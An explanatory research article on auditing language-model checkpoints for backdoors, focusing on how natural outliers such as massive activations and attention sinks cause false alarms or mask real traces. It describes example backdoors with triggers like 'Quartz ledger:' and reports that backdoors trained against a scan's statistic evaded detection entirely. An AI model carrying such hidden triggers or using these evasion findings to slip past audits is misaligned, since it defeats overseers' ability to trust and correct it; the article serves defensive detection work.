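# Natural outliers in language models as a source of false alarms in backdoor audits of checkpoints

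## How an audit looks for anomalies, and why natural outliers matter

A backdoor audit checks a language model for hidden behaviour that someone planted during training. The auditor usually works on a checkpoint, the saved file of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Auditors seldom know which input triggers the hidden behaviour, so many audits look for anomalies instead. They flag a checkpoint when some statistic of its weights, or of the values it computes while running, lies far outside the normal range. Ordinary training also produces extreme values, and these natural outliers can make a checkpoint look suspicious when nobody has tampered with it.

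### The auditor's situation

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes teams that pay a contractor to adapt a model, download one from a public hub or receive regular updates from a supplier. Each time, they must decide whether to trust the new weights. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. Their malware was in the file or in the chat template (the fixed text that software puts around each prompt), which is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights. In a February 2026 post on its security blog, Microsoft describes malware scanners as the first defence against tampered code, but says that model poisoning trains a conditional instruction into the weights and leaves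 no foreign code to find.

A difference between a checkpoint and the published original does not prove that the checkpoint has a backdoor, either. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. Individuals upload most of these models, and every one differs from its original by design.

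A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker implants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe this as a conditional policy in which the model draws its output from a target distribution if the trigger is present and from its baseline distribution otherwise. In an example from Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. Poisoned training examples then teach it to agree with the user whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Its accuracy on prompts without that phrase is unchanged. A trigger need not be a fixed phrase. For the *ToxScreen* benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored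 models, including some that respond to a style of slang and others that respond to any mention of a particular person.

Testing finds such a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger. Khilar's example phrase is four tokens long, and the model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings. Auditors cannot test them all, so they are interested in methods that examine the checkpoint itself.

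Studies differ in what else they assume the auditor has. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume only the model files. Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor also knows which harmful behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no trusted copy of the model. Khilar and Bulut also give the auditor a reference model, which is a trusted checkpoint from which the suspect descends, and a few clean fine-tunes of it. Those clean models form a null population, the set an auditor uses to learn what is normal. The largest research effort on the problem was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that the focus is on finished models because organisations often acquire them with little or no view of how they were trained.

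### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the version that Meta's Llama models use and that later open models such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a table converts each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block F updates the vector h in the same way:

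h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

Blocks only add to the stream, so a very large number added by one block stays there until a later block adds its negative. The numbers computed while the model runs are called activations and, unlike the weights, they depend on the input.

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length before a block uses it. For a vector h with d coordinates, RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the vector's length. One extreme coordinate increases that length and so shrinks all the others. For example, if 4,095 of a vector's 4,096 coordinates have size 1 and the other has size 3,000, the vector's length is about 3,001 and RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by about 64/3,001. The extreme coordinate ends up near 64 and each of the rest near 0.02.

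The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one, which gives a score s_j for each token j. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights, where the weight on token j is exp(s_j) divided by the sum of exp(s_k) over all the tokens k being compared. The block uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. Each layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head must distribute its full attention even when none of the tokens contain useful information for it.

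The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It makes two projections of the token's vector into a space typically three or four times as wide, multiplies them element by element, and projects the result back down. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector again and multiplies it by a final matrix to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, is a common way to install either a legitimate skill or a backdoor. The weight difference, ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference, is the change fine-tuning made to each matrix. Many people distribute only a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank set of weight changes that the user adds to the base model. The change to each adapted matrix is then a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 16, the adapter holds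 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The method itself concentrates the weight difference in a few directions, regardless of who trained the adapter or why.

### Kinds of scan, and how to score them

A scan of a single checkpoint's weights computes statistics of each matrix, such as its largest entry, norm or singular values, and compares them with those of clean models. A scan of the weight difference subtracts the reference model's weights from the checkpoint's and searches the result for anomalies. A scan of activations and attention runs the model on chosen inputs and looks for unusual internal values or attention patterns.

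Researchers test a scan on models they already know to be clean or backdoored. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored models that the scan correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Bulut fine-tuned a model of 270 million parameters many times, with and without a backdoor that redirects web requests in generated code. A script summarised each weight difference on one page, and a language model used that page to classify the fine-tuned model. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, a TPR of 85 percent, and 7 of 320 clean ones, an FPR of 2.2 percent.

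Both rates depend on where the auditor sets the threshold for an alarm. A third measure, the AUC, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the scan scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which penalizes confident errors heavily, as its main measure. It switched to AUC after the competing teams had put much of their effort into calibrating probabilities. A user can't determine from the AUC alone how many clean models a scan will flag at the threshold in use.

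### The argument behind an anomaly alarm

An auditor who treats an anomaly as a warning relies on an argument that few papers write out in full:

1. A backdoor leaves an unusual trace in the weights or activations.
2. Clean models rarely show such a trace.
3. So an unusual trace is evidence of a backdoor.

There are good reasons to expect a backdoor to leave a trace. Khilar argues that if fine-tuning taught a model to detect one token, the early matrices that process that token must have changed by an unusually large amount for it and not for others, and calls this a fingerprint. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a trace in attention. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt attends little to them. For scans of a single checkpoint, Reese and colleagues include the minimum and maximum weight among the basic features because outliers "may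 signal backdoor embedding".

A trace is evidence of a backdoor to the extent that it is more common among backdoored models than among clean ones. For a yes-or-no alarm, this is measured by the true positive rate (TPR) divided by the false positive rate (FPR), which is about 39 in Bulut's main experiment. That is strong evidence, but the clean models were fine-tunes of one small base model on the same kind of task with the same settings, and Bulut did not try reference models made with a different recipe. How likely a flagged checkpoint is to contain a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

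A backdoor may not leave a detectable trace if the attacker trains the model to hide it. Khilar trained backdoored models with an extra penalty on the statistic that the scan uses. The scan then failed to identify the trigger in any of them, and the backdoor still worked every time. Reese and colleagues argue that traces may be faint even without such effort, because a large network trained on a simple task has many spare parameters, and the changes that a backdoor needs can be hard to detect among them.

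Natural outliers cast doubt on the claim that clean models rarely show such a trace. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) describes massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, where a handful of coordinates in the residual stream reach 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes attention sinks, a few tokens that consistently receive a disproportionate share of attention. Weights can be outliers too. Some single-checkpoint scans record the maximum weight, and Sun and colleagues found anomalously large entries in the feed-forward matrices that create massive activations in Llama 2 7B.

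These three papers measured the outliers but did not run a backdoor scan, so the claim that such outliers set off false alarms is an inference from how the scans compute their scores. Khilar comes closer to measuring this directly. For each of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model, Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly the weight difference acts on them. The two rankings correlated at +0.78, so most of what the raw statistic picked up was a property of the base model. Khilar corrected for this by converting each token's score to a z-score, its distance from the average of the clean fine-tunes in standard deviations. Without that step, the method recovered no triggers.

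### Three ways a natural outlier can mislead

In an audit, a confound is any property of a checkpoint, other than a backdoor, that can change the scan's score while the checkpoint's backdoor status stays the same. Statisticians usually also require the property to be associated with backdoor status. A test collection can meet that condition by accident, for instance when the clean models come from one training recipe and the backdoored models from another. A scan can then get a high AUC by detecting the recipe rather than the backdoors.

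The simplest case is a false alarm, in which a natural outlier pushes a clean checkpoint's score over the threshold. Whether this happens depends as much on the null population, the clean models used for comparison, as on the checkpoint. The checkpoint's massive activations look normal if those models all share them, but look like tampering if the models come from a family that has none or has them in other dimensions.

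A natural outlier can also hide a real backdoor trace by inflating the standard deviation. Suppose a scan computes z-scores over 1,000 values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a backdoor has raised one of them to 6. That value has a z-score of about 5.9 and stands out. If one natural outlier of 300 replaces an ordinary value, the standard deviation rises to about 9.5 and the z-score of the backdoor's value falls to about 0.6. The scan then flags the natural outlier, at 31 standard deviations, and misses the backdoor's value. Medians and other robust statistics reduce this effect, but the natural outlier still ranks first.

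*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar loss of first place. The experiment drew 512 free-running outputs from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of them was related to the backdoor. An activation-based score ranked that output second, with a z-score of 7.40. The first and third outputs were strings of numbers, essentially noise. An auditor who read only the top candidate would have missed the clue. The strings show that harmless outliers can outrank a real trace, but the experiment did not establish why they scored so high, so they cannot be attributed to massive activations or attention sinks in particular.

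Lastly, a natural outlier may lie where a backdoor acts. Reese and colleagues examined a poisoned Llama 2 model whose trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", stood at the end of the user's prompt. The model's attention to the trigger was high, but so was its attention to full stops and to the labels that the chat template inserts, whether or not the trigger was present. One of those labels came directly after the trigger. Reese and colleagues did not analyse a clean copy of the model, and they summed attention over the trigger's seven tokens, which by itself raises the total. It is therefore unclear how much of the attention in that part of the text was due to the backdoor. An auditor who counts such a region risks flagging the model for the wrong reason, but excluding it as naturally extreme discards any evidence the backdoor left there.

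### Natural outliers and natural trojans

The TrojAI programme used a similar term, "natural trojan", for something else. Reese and colleagues define natural trojans as unintended harmful behaviour that arises from patterns, biases or correlations in training data that nobody has tampered with. Their simplest example is an image classifier that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Someone who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger. A natural trojan is unusual behaviour and need not involve an extreme weight or activation, whereas a natural outlier is an unusual number inside the model, such as a massive activation, and may accompany ordinary output.

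Natural trojans mainly cause trouble for audits that search for an input with a suspicious effect, because the search may succeed even in a clean model. The evidence on how often this happens comes from image classifiers and is mixed. *EX-RAY* (2021), a method for telling planted backdoors from natural features, reported that up to 40 percent of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural backdoors, and that these caused many false positives. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) concluded that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones. Reese and colleagues reached a milder conclusion from a later round, where the patches that fooled clean models did so less reliably than planted triggers. In the second round's test set, at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged only 2 of 72 clean models. The two figures for that round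 can both be right, because a model may contain a natural backdoor that a good detector has learned to filter out.

The programme's evaluators also tried to find the cause of false alarms, which few studies do. They identified the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged and compared their training settings with those of the other clean models. In most rounds, these were 4 to 14 percent of the clean models. The misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs), but the pattern did not hold in every round, and many models with the same settings raised no alarm. The comparison covered settings and training results but not extreme weights or activations, so it does not show how many of those false alarms came from natural outliers.

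## Massive activations in untampered models

A massive activation is a single number in the residual stream that is thousands of times larger than most of the numbers around it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and a loose criterion for it. The magnitude must exceed 100 and be at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. Here, a hidden state means the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens at one layer. The first author, Mingjie Sun, is a different researcher from Shangwen Sun, who led *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

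### Size, location and function

Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured these magnitudes and locations in three open models:

| Model | Two largest values | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or newline |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100 and 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

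The largest value in Llama 2 70B exceeds 15,000. Such values are very rare. For a short sentence, at most four of the about 40,000 numbers in a hidden state of Llama 2 7B are massive. The massive values appear abruptly, in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the fourth of Llama 2 13B, and stay nearly constant until the last few layers.

The size of massive activations depends little on the input text. Across 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5 percent of the average. In Llama 2 13B, the standard deviation was about 1 percent of the average.

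The models nevertheless depend on these few numbers. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Neither did replacing the massive ones with their averages, which left accuracy at 68.94 percent. The model needs these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text, so they work like a bias, the constant b in y = Wx + b.

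### Outlier features and the earlier BERT findings

A massive activation is one enormous value at a single token, while an outlier feature is a hidden dimension with smaller but still extreme values at many tokens. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, describes outlier features with very large values at up to 75 percent of token positions and in most layers. One example dimension has the values −60, −45, −51, −35, −20 and −67, while 99.9 percent of dimensions have values more like −0.10, −0.23 and 0.08.

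Mingjie Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations and outlier features occur in the same dimensions. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than 25 percent of layers and at more than 6 percent of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. Llama 2 7B had 10 such dimensions and Llama 2 13B had 25, and none of them contained a massive activation. Other writers use the terms more loosely. For instance, Shangwen Sun and colleagues credit the work on outlier features with discovering massive activations.

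In an earlier paper, *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found extreme values in the weights of BERT and similar encoders, an older type of transformer in which every token can attend to the whole text. These outliers are in the scaling factors and biases of LayerNorm, BERT's normalisation step. They emerge early in pre-training and occupy the same dimension throughout the model. Since LayerNorm applies the same parameters to every token, their effect is not limited to a few positions.

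However, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that the size of the hidden values in these dimensions correlates with how often the token occurs in the pre-training data. They also confirmed that BERT-base relies heavily on these dimensions, since disabling only 48 individual parameters, out of 110 million, cut its performance on a language-inference test by nearly 30 percent.

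An auditor can read the BERT outliers directly from the checkpoint, but has to run a model to observe its massive activations or outlier features, so the choice of scan affects which outliers an audit can find.

### How a massive activation arises

Shangwen Sun and colleagues followed the largest values through each attention and feed-forward block. In seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, the values jump near the start of the network, stay level through the middle and drop near the end. They list the blocks responsible for these changes in each model.

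The jump comes from a feed-forward block, which computes

F(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the token's vector after RMSNorm, the three W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)) is close to x when x is large and positive, and close to 0 when x is large and negative. When SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, each output coordinate k is approximately a sum of products of two linear functions of h, and so approximately a quadratic form hᵀS_k h, where S_k is a symmetric matrix built from the weights.

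In most dimensions S_k is unremarkable. In the few that spike, one eigenvalue g_k is far larger than the others, and the output is approximately

F(h)_k ≈ g_k (s · h)²

where s is the corresponding unit eigenvector. RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, so (s · h)² equals d cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a token that points exactly along s receives 4,096 g_k. For a random direction cos²θ averages 1/4,096, so a typical token receives only about g_k. The spiking dimensions share nearly the same s, which is why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

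The first token points along s because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so an early attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever text follows, and that map turns it towards s. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this by placing each token in the vocabulary first. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of tokens, depending on the model, produced massive activations there, but they rarely did so in later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed since the start of training. Full stops and newlines can turn towards s in a similar way because they attend mainly to themselves in the early layers.

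After the jump, the residual stream carries the massive activation through the middle blocks almost unchanged, because the amounts those blocks add to these dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. One or more late blocks then cancel it by writing a value of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 writes the massive activation and that of layer 31, out of 32, removes it. In Qwen2.5 14B, four late blocks together cancel it.

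Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this explanation. To test the assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged, they compared its input and output for first tokens in six models. Only Llama 2 7B came close, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the similarity was 0.23, and the output's norm was 16 percent of the input's.

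Mao and colleagues base their alternative on a single coordinate of h. In Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 of the first token was 8.8 on entering the feed-forward block, while the token's other coordinates were all below 2 in magnitude. The researchers then fed the block random vectors. The output contained massive activations when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

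They also proved that as the value x of one such coordinate grows, the output approaches x² times a fixed mixture of columns of W_down. SiLU shuts off every intermediate unit whose gate weight for that coordinate has the opposite sign to x, and in the other units both factors grow in proportion to x. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single column accounts for 99.98 percent of the squared mixing coefficients, and that column already has the shape of a massive activation.

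Both papers find quadratic growth in an early feed-forward block, driven by a few unusual weights. The proof explains how the growth can be quadratic even where SiLU changes most of its input, so it is the better general account. Mao and colleagues do not explain why the gating coordinate is large. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* suggests a possible reason, finding that in Qwen3-4B the RMSNorm just before the responsible feed-forward block has learned scaling factors that enlarge the first token far more than the others. Neither paper tests whether this raises the gating coordinate.

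A smaller disagreement concerns how many layers produce massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* attributes their emergence to exactly one layer in every model it examines, but Shangwen Sun and colleagues list two blocks for Qwen2.5 7B, in its fourth and fifth layers.

### What normalisation does to the token

Each later block applies RMSNorm to the token's vector, which shrinks everything except the massive activation nearly to zero. If one of 4,096 coordinates equals 1,500 and the rest equal 0.5, the large coordinate becomes about 64 and each of the others about 0.02, as in the earlier RMSNorm example, which had the same proportions. Without the massive activation, each of the others would become 1, about 47 times larger. Doubling the massive activation to 3,000 would halve the others but hardly change the large coordinate, because no coordinate can exceed √4,096 = 64 after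 RMSNorm.

The result is a sparse vector that is nearly the same for every token with that massive activation. Even if a second token had the same large value but the opposite sign in all 4,095 other coordinates, its cosine similarity to the first would be 0.999. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the vectors for tokens with massive activations pointed in various directions before the jump and in almost the same direction afterwards. This nearly constant vector gives later attention heads a fixed target, which is one way an attention sink can form.

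The size of an outlier therefore depends heavily on where a scan reads the activations. The same coordinate is 1,500 in the residual stream and 64 after normalisation, before any learned scaling.

### How massive activations develop during training

Massive activations are absent when training begins. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) studied how they develop in Pythia, a set of nine models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints throughout training. For each layer, they tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median. By the end of training, after 143,000 steps, this ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 in the largest. The smallest model does not meet the 2024 criterion, although its top activations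 stand out in the same way.

The first few and last few layers usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. In most middle layers the ratio was still rising when training ended. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted both patterns with one curve:

f(t) = A · e^(−βx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step. The logarithm produces the rise, the exponential gradually cancels it, and K is the level at which the ratio would eventually settle. The average R² across 188 layers was 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit. A high R² is easier to reach here because the curve has five free parameters for each layer and some layers had as few as 27 data points. The formula summarises the trajectories well, but no theory yet explains its form.

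The same study tested how well a model's design predicts the five parameters. On held-out layers, the best predictor reached an R² of 0.85 for the settling level K but only 0.06 for γ, which largely determines when the peak occurs. All of those layers came from Pythia models, which have similar designs, so the result may not carry over to other families.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, asked which dimensions acquire the large values and what limits those values' growth. They trained small models, starting at 51 million parameters, and analysed the published Pythia checkpoints.

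Which dimensions hold the largest activations depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different seeds. The three largest activations are in dimensions 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the final top three became the largest early in training, by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and remained so to the end.

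In the paper's experiments, weight decay opposes the growth of massive activations, although the subtitle includes the phrase "Weight-Decay-Driven Growth". Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, pushes in the other direction. It divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's usual size, so a small but persistent gradient can have a large cumulative effect. The activation grows until the two forces balance, and they balance sooner when decay is stronger. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size varied roughly as one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak. When they switched decay off near the peak, the median activation kept rising, whereas with decay left on it fell by 11 percent even at a constant learning rate.

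Weight decay does not fully explain the later decline of the massive activation itself. In the 51-million-parameter model, the weights that write the activation were still growing while the activation shrank. McClendon and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Over the rest of training, the large values gather in fewer dimensions. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410m, the top three dimensions' share of the squared length of the token's activation vector rose from 55 to 99 percent. These dimensions are partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the token by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08. Why some dimensions stay large while others shrink is unknown.

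Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues conclude that a model's design governs the emergence of massive activations, while McClendon and colleagues call it a matter of chance. Both findings can hold, because the design can determine the size of the ratio even if it doesn't determine the dimension where the activations appear. The two studies also measure size differently. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the activation itself peaked near step 20,000 and then fell, but the ratio climbed steadily to about 400 because the median fell faster. The steady rise of the ratio in Pythia's middle layers therefore doesn't prove that the activations there were still growing.

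Researchers also disagree about why training produces massive activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues argue that attention needs a constant bias and that the model builds one from an uninformative token. When they trained a small GPT-2 model with explicit learned biases in its attention heads, massive activations did not form. McClendon and colleagues build on a different explanation: a large activation protects the first token from the gradients of all later tokens, because RMSNorm divides those gradients by the size of the token's vector. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they attribute the effect to the overall size of the vector, and the largest dimension is only one contributor to that size.

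Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) offer a third account in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They report that the rise of massive activations during pre-training closely tracks the model's accuracy under deliberate perturbations of its token embeddings. They argue that massive activations push representations away from the points where the network's response changes abruptly. These explanations could all be true. However, a correlation over training is weaker evidence than an experiment that prevents the activations from forming.

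### Which architectures have them

The design of the model has a strong effect on size. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training with one change at a time:

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Older GELU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 688 |
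| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 637 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm on outputs, input normalisation for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training data | 9.5 | 1,848 |

The type of feed-forward block affects how efficiently a model builds up large values, but even a model without such blocks reaches 637. Normalisation matters more. The baseline uses pre-norm, which normalises each block's input but leaves its output unbounded. Adding an RMSNorm to the output limits how much any block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so it cannot turn one huge value into a sparse constant vector. Both changes shrink the largest activation without worsening text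 prediction. However, a model that reaches 520 is still above 100 and could meet the 2024 criterion, depending on its median.

These results are consistent with the collapse that Mingjie Sun and colleagues saw after zeroing massive activations. A model that develops these activations during training depends on them, but training can also produce an equally good model without them.

Many recent models, unlike the standard transformer, use linear attention in most layers. Linear attention replaces the comparison of every pair of tokens with a running summary of fixed size, so long texts take less computation to process. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied hybrids that insert a full attention layer at intervals. Massive activations in these models spike just before each full attention layer and subside after it, rather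 than forming one long plateau.

In hybrids with one full attention layer in every twelve, the largest value in each stretch of linear layers came immediately before full attention in at least 99.4 percent of cases. To test whether full attention determines where the spike occurs, Su and colleagues trained models with 340 million parameters and a single full attention layer placed early, in the middle or late, and found that the spike moved with that layer.

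The gaps between the spikes fill in as a larger share of layers uses full attention. In one 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid, activations between spikes averaged 18 percent of the height of the lower of the two neighbouring spikes when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78 percent when one in three did. When every layer uses full attention, the spikes merge into the familiar plateau.

The pattern recurs in 12 public checkpoints with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. Qwen3.5 has gates on its full attention layers, similar to those that nearly eliminated massive activations in experiments by Shangwen Sun and colleagues. It still has both the spikes and the raised values between them. In the hybrids that Su and colleagues trained, such gates also made the spikes much smaller without removing them.

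### What an auditor can predict

The layers where massive activations appear are fairly predictable. In a standard pre-norm transformer, they should emerge at an early feed-forward block, within the first seven layers or so of the models studied, and disappear near the end. In a hybrid, a spike should appear before each full attention layer. An auditor who expected a hybrid to follow the standard pattern would mistake these repeated spikes for an abnormality, when they result from the model's design.

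The affected tokens are also partly predictable. The first token is nearly always among them, but whether punctuation and common words are affected depends on the model. McClendon and colleagues found that even the position of the main token could change with the random seed.

The seed determines the dimension, so an auditor cannot predict it from the architecture but can find it quickly in a given checkpoint. Mao and colleagues ran short sequences of random tokens and looked for the first token's feed-forward outputs that exceeded both 100 and ten times the median. Shangwen Sun and colleagues showed that dimensions with massive activations have exceptionally large S_k matrices, which can be computed from the weights alone. In Llama 3 8B, this method picks out dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062.

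A fine-tuned model probably has massive activations in the same dimensions as its base model, because these dimensions settle early in pre-training and change little afterwards. There is direct evidence that the layers carry over. Su and colleagues found massive activations at closely matching locations in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Kimi Linear, although their sizes differed. A trusted base model is therefore a better guide to the expected dimensions than a separately trained model of the same design.

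Size is the least dependable property of massive activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation in clean models ranged from 1,447 to 12,275 when they changed only the learning rate and weight decay. It exceeded 42,000 in another clean model, which they trained to predict only tokens far into a text. A scan whose threshold was set on models from one training recipe could therefore flag a clean model from another, though none of these studies tested that. The studies also did not examine backdoored models, so they leave open whether implanting a backdoor changes massive activations.

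## Attention sinks in untampered models

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after finding that a model's predictions collapsed once the first few tokens of the text were dropped from the stored context. Sinks often form on the same tokens as massive activations, but a sink consists of large attention weights between tokens, while massive activations are large values in the residual stream.

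### How to measure a sink

Several later studies use a measure from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, it averages the attention that all T tokens of a text pay to the first one:

α = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T) / T

Here A_i is the weight that token i gives to the first token. A head counts as a sink head if α exceeds 0.3, and a model's sink rate is the percentage of its heads that are sink heads. If every token attended equally to itself and the tokens before it, α would be about 0.07 in a text of 64 tokens, the length Gu and colleagues used. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and fairly insensitive to text length, and they note that there is no principled way to choose the best value.

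They found these sink rates in four released models:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The zeros result from how these models represent position. Mistral and Llama use position only when they compare queries with keys, so if a text repeats one token, every token has the same residual stream. All the tokens then have massive activations, so none stands out and attention spreads across them. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so its first token remains distinct. An auditor who probed a clean Llama model with repeated tokens would therefore see its usual attention pattern disappear.

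Other studies report the average share of attention on the first token, which can differ from the sink rate. If half of a model's heads give the first token 90 percent of their attention and the other half give it none, the sink rate is 50 percent and the average share is 45 percent. If every head gives it 29 percent, the sink rate is zero and the average share is 29 percent.

### Why softmax encourages sinks

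Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing useful must still assign all its attention, and a sink receives the surplus. Suppose a head compares 1,000 tokens, of which one scores 8 and the other 999 score 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the first gets 2,981 / (2,981 + 999), or about 75 percent of the attention, and each of the others gets about 0.025 percent. In a text of 64 tokens, a token with the same score would get 98 percent.

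This is harmless only if the sink also contributes little to the head's output, which is a weighted average of value vectors. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. If the sink in the example had a value vector of zero, the head's output would be a quarter of the average of the other 999 values. The first token's key vectors are also short, but it gets high scores because their direction is close to that of the other tokens' queries.

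Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight independently. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate fell from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, and massive activations disappeared too. The prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models they kept the sigmoid but rescaled its weights to add up to 1, and the sinks returned. The sinks therefore depend more on the requirement that the weights add up to 1 than on the exponential in softmax.

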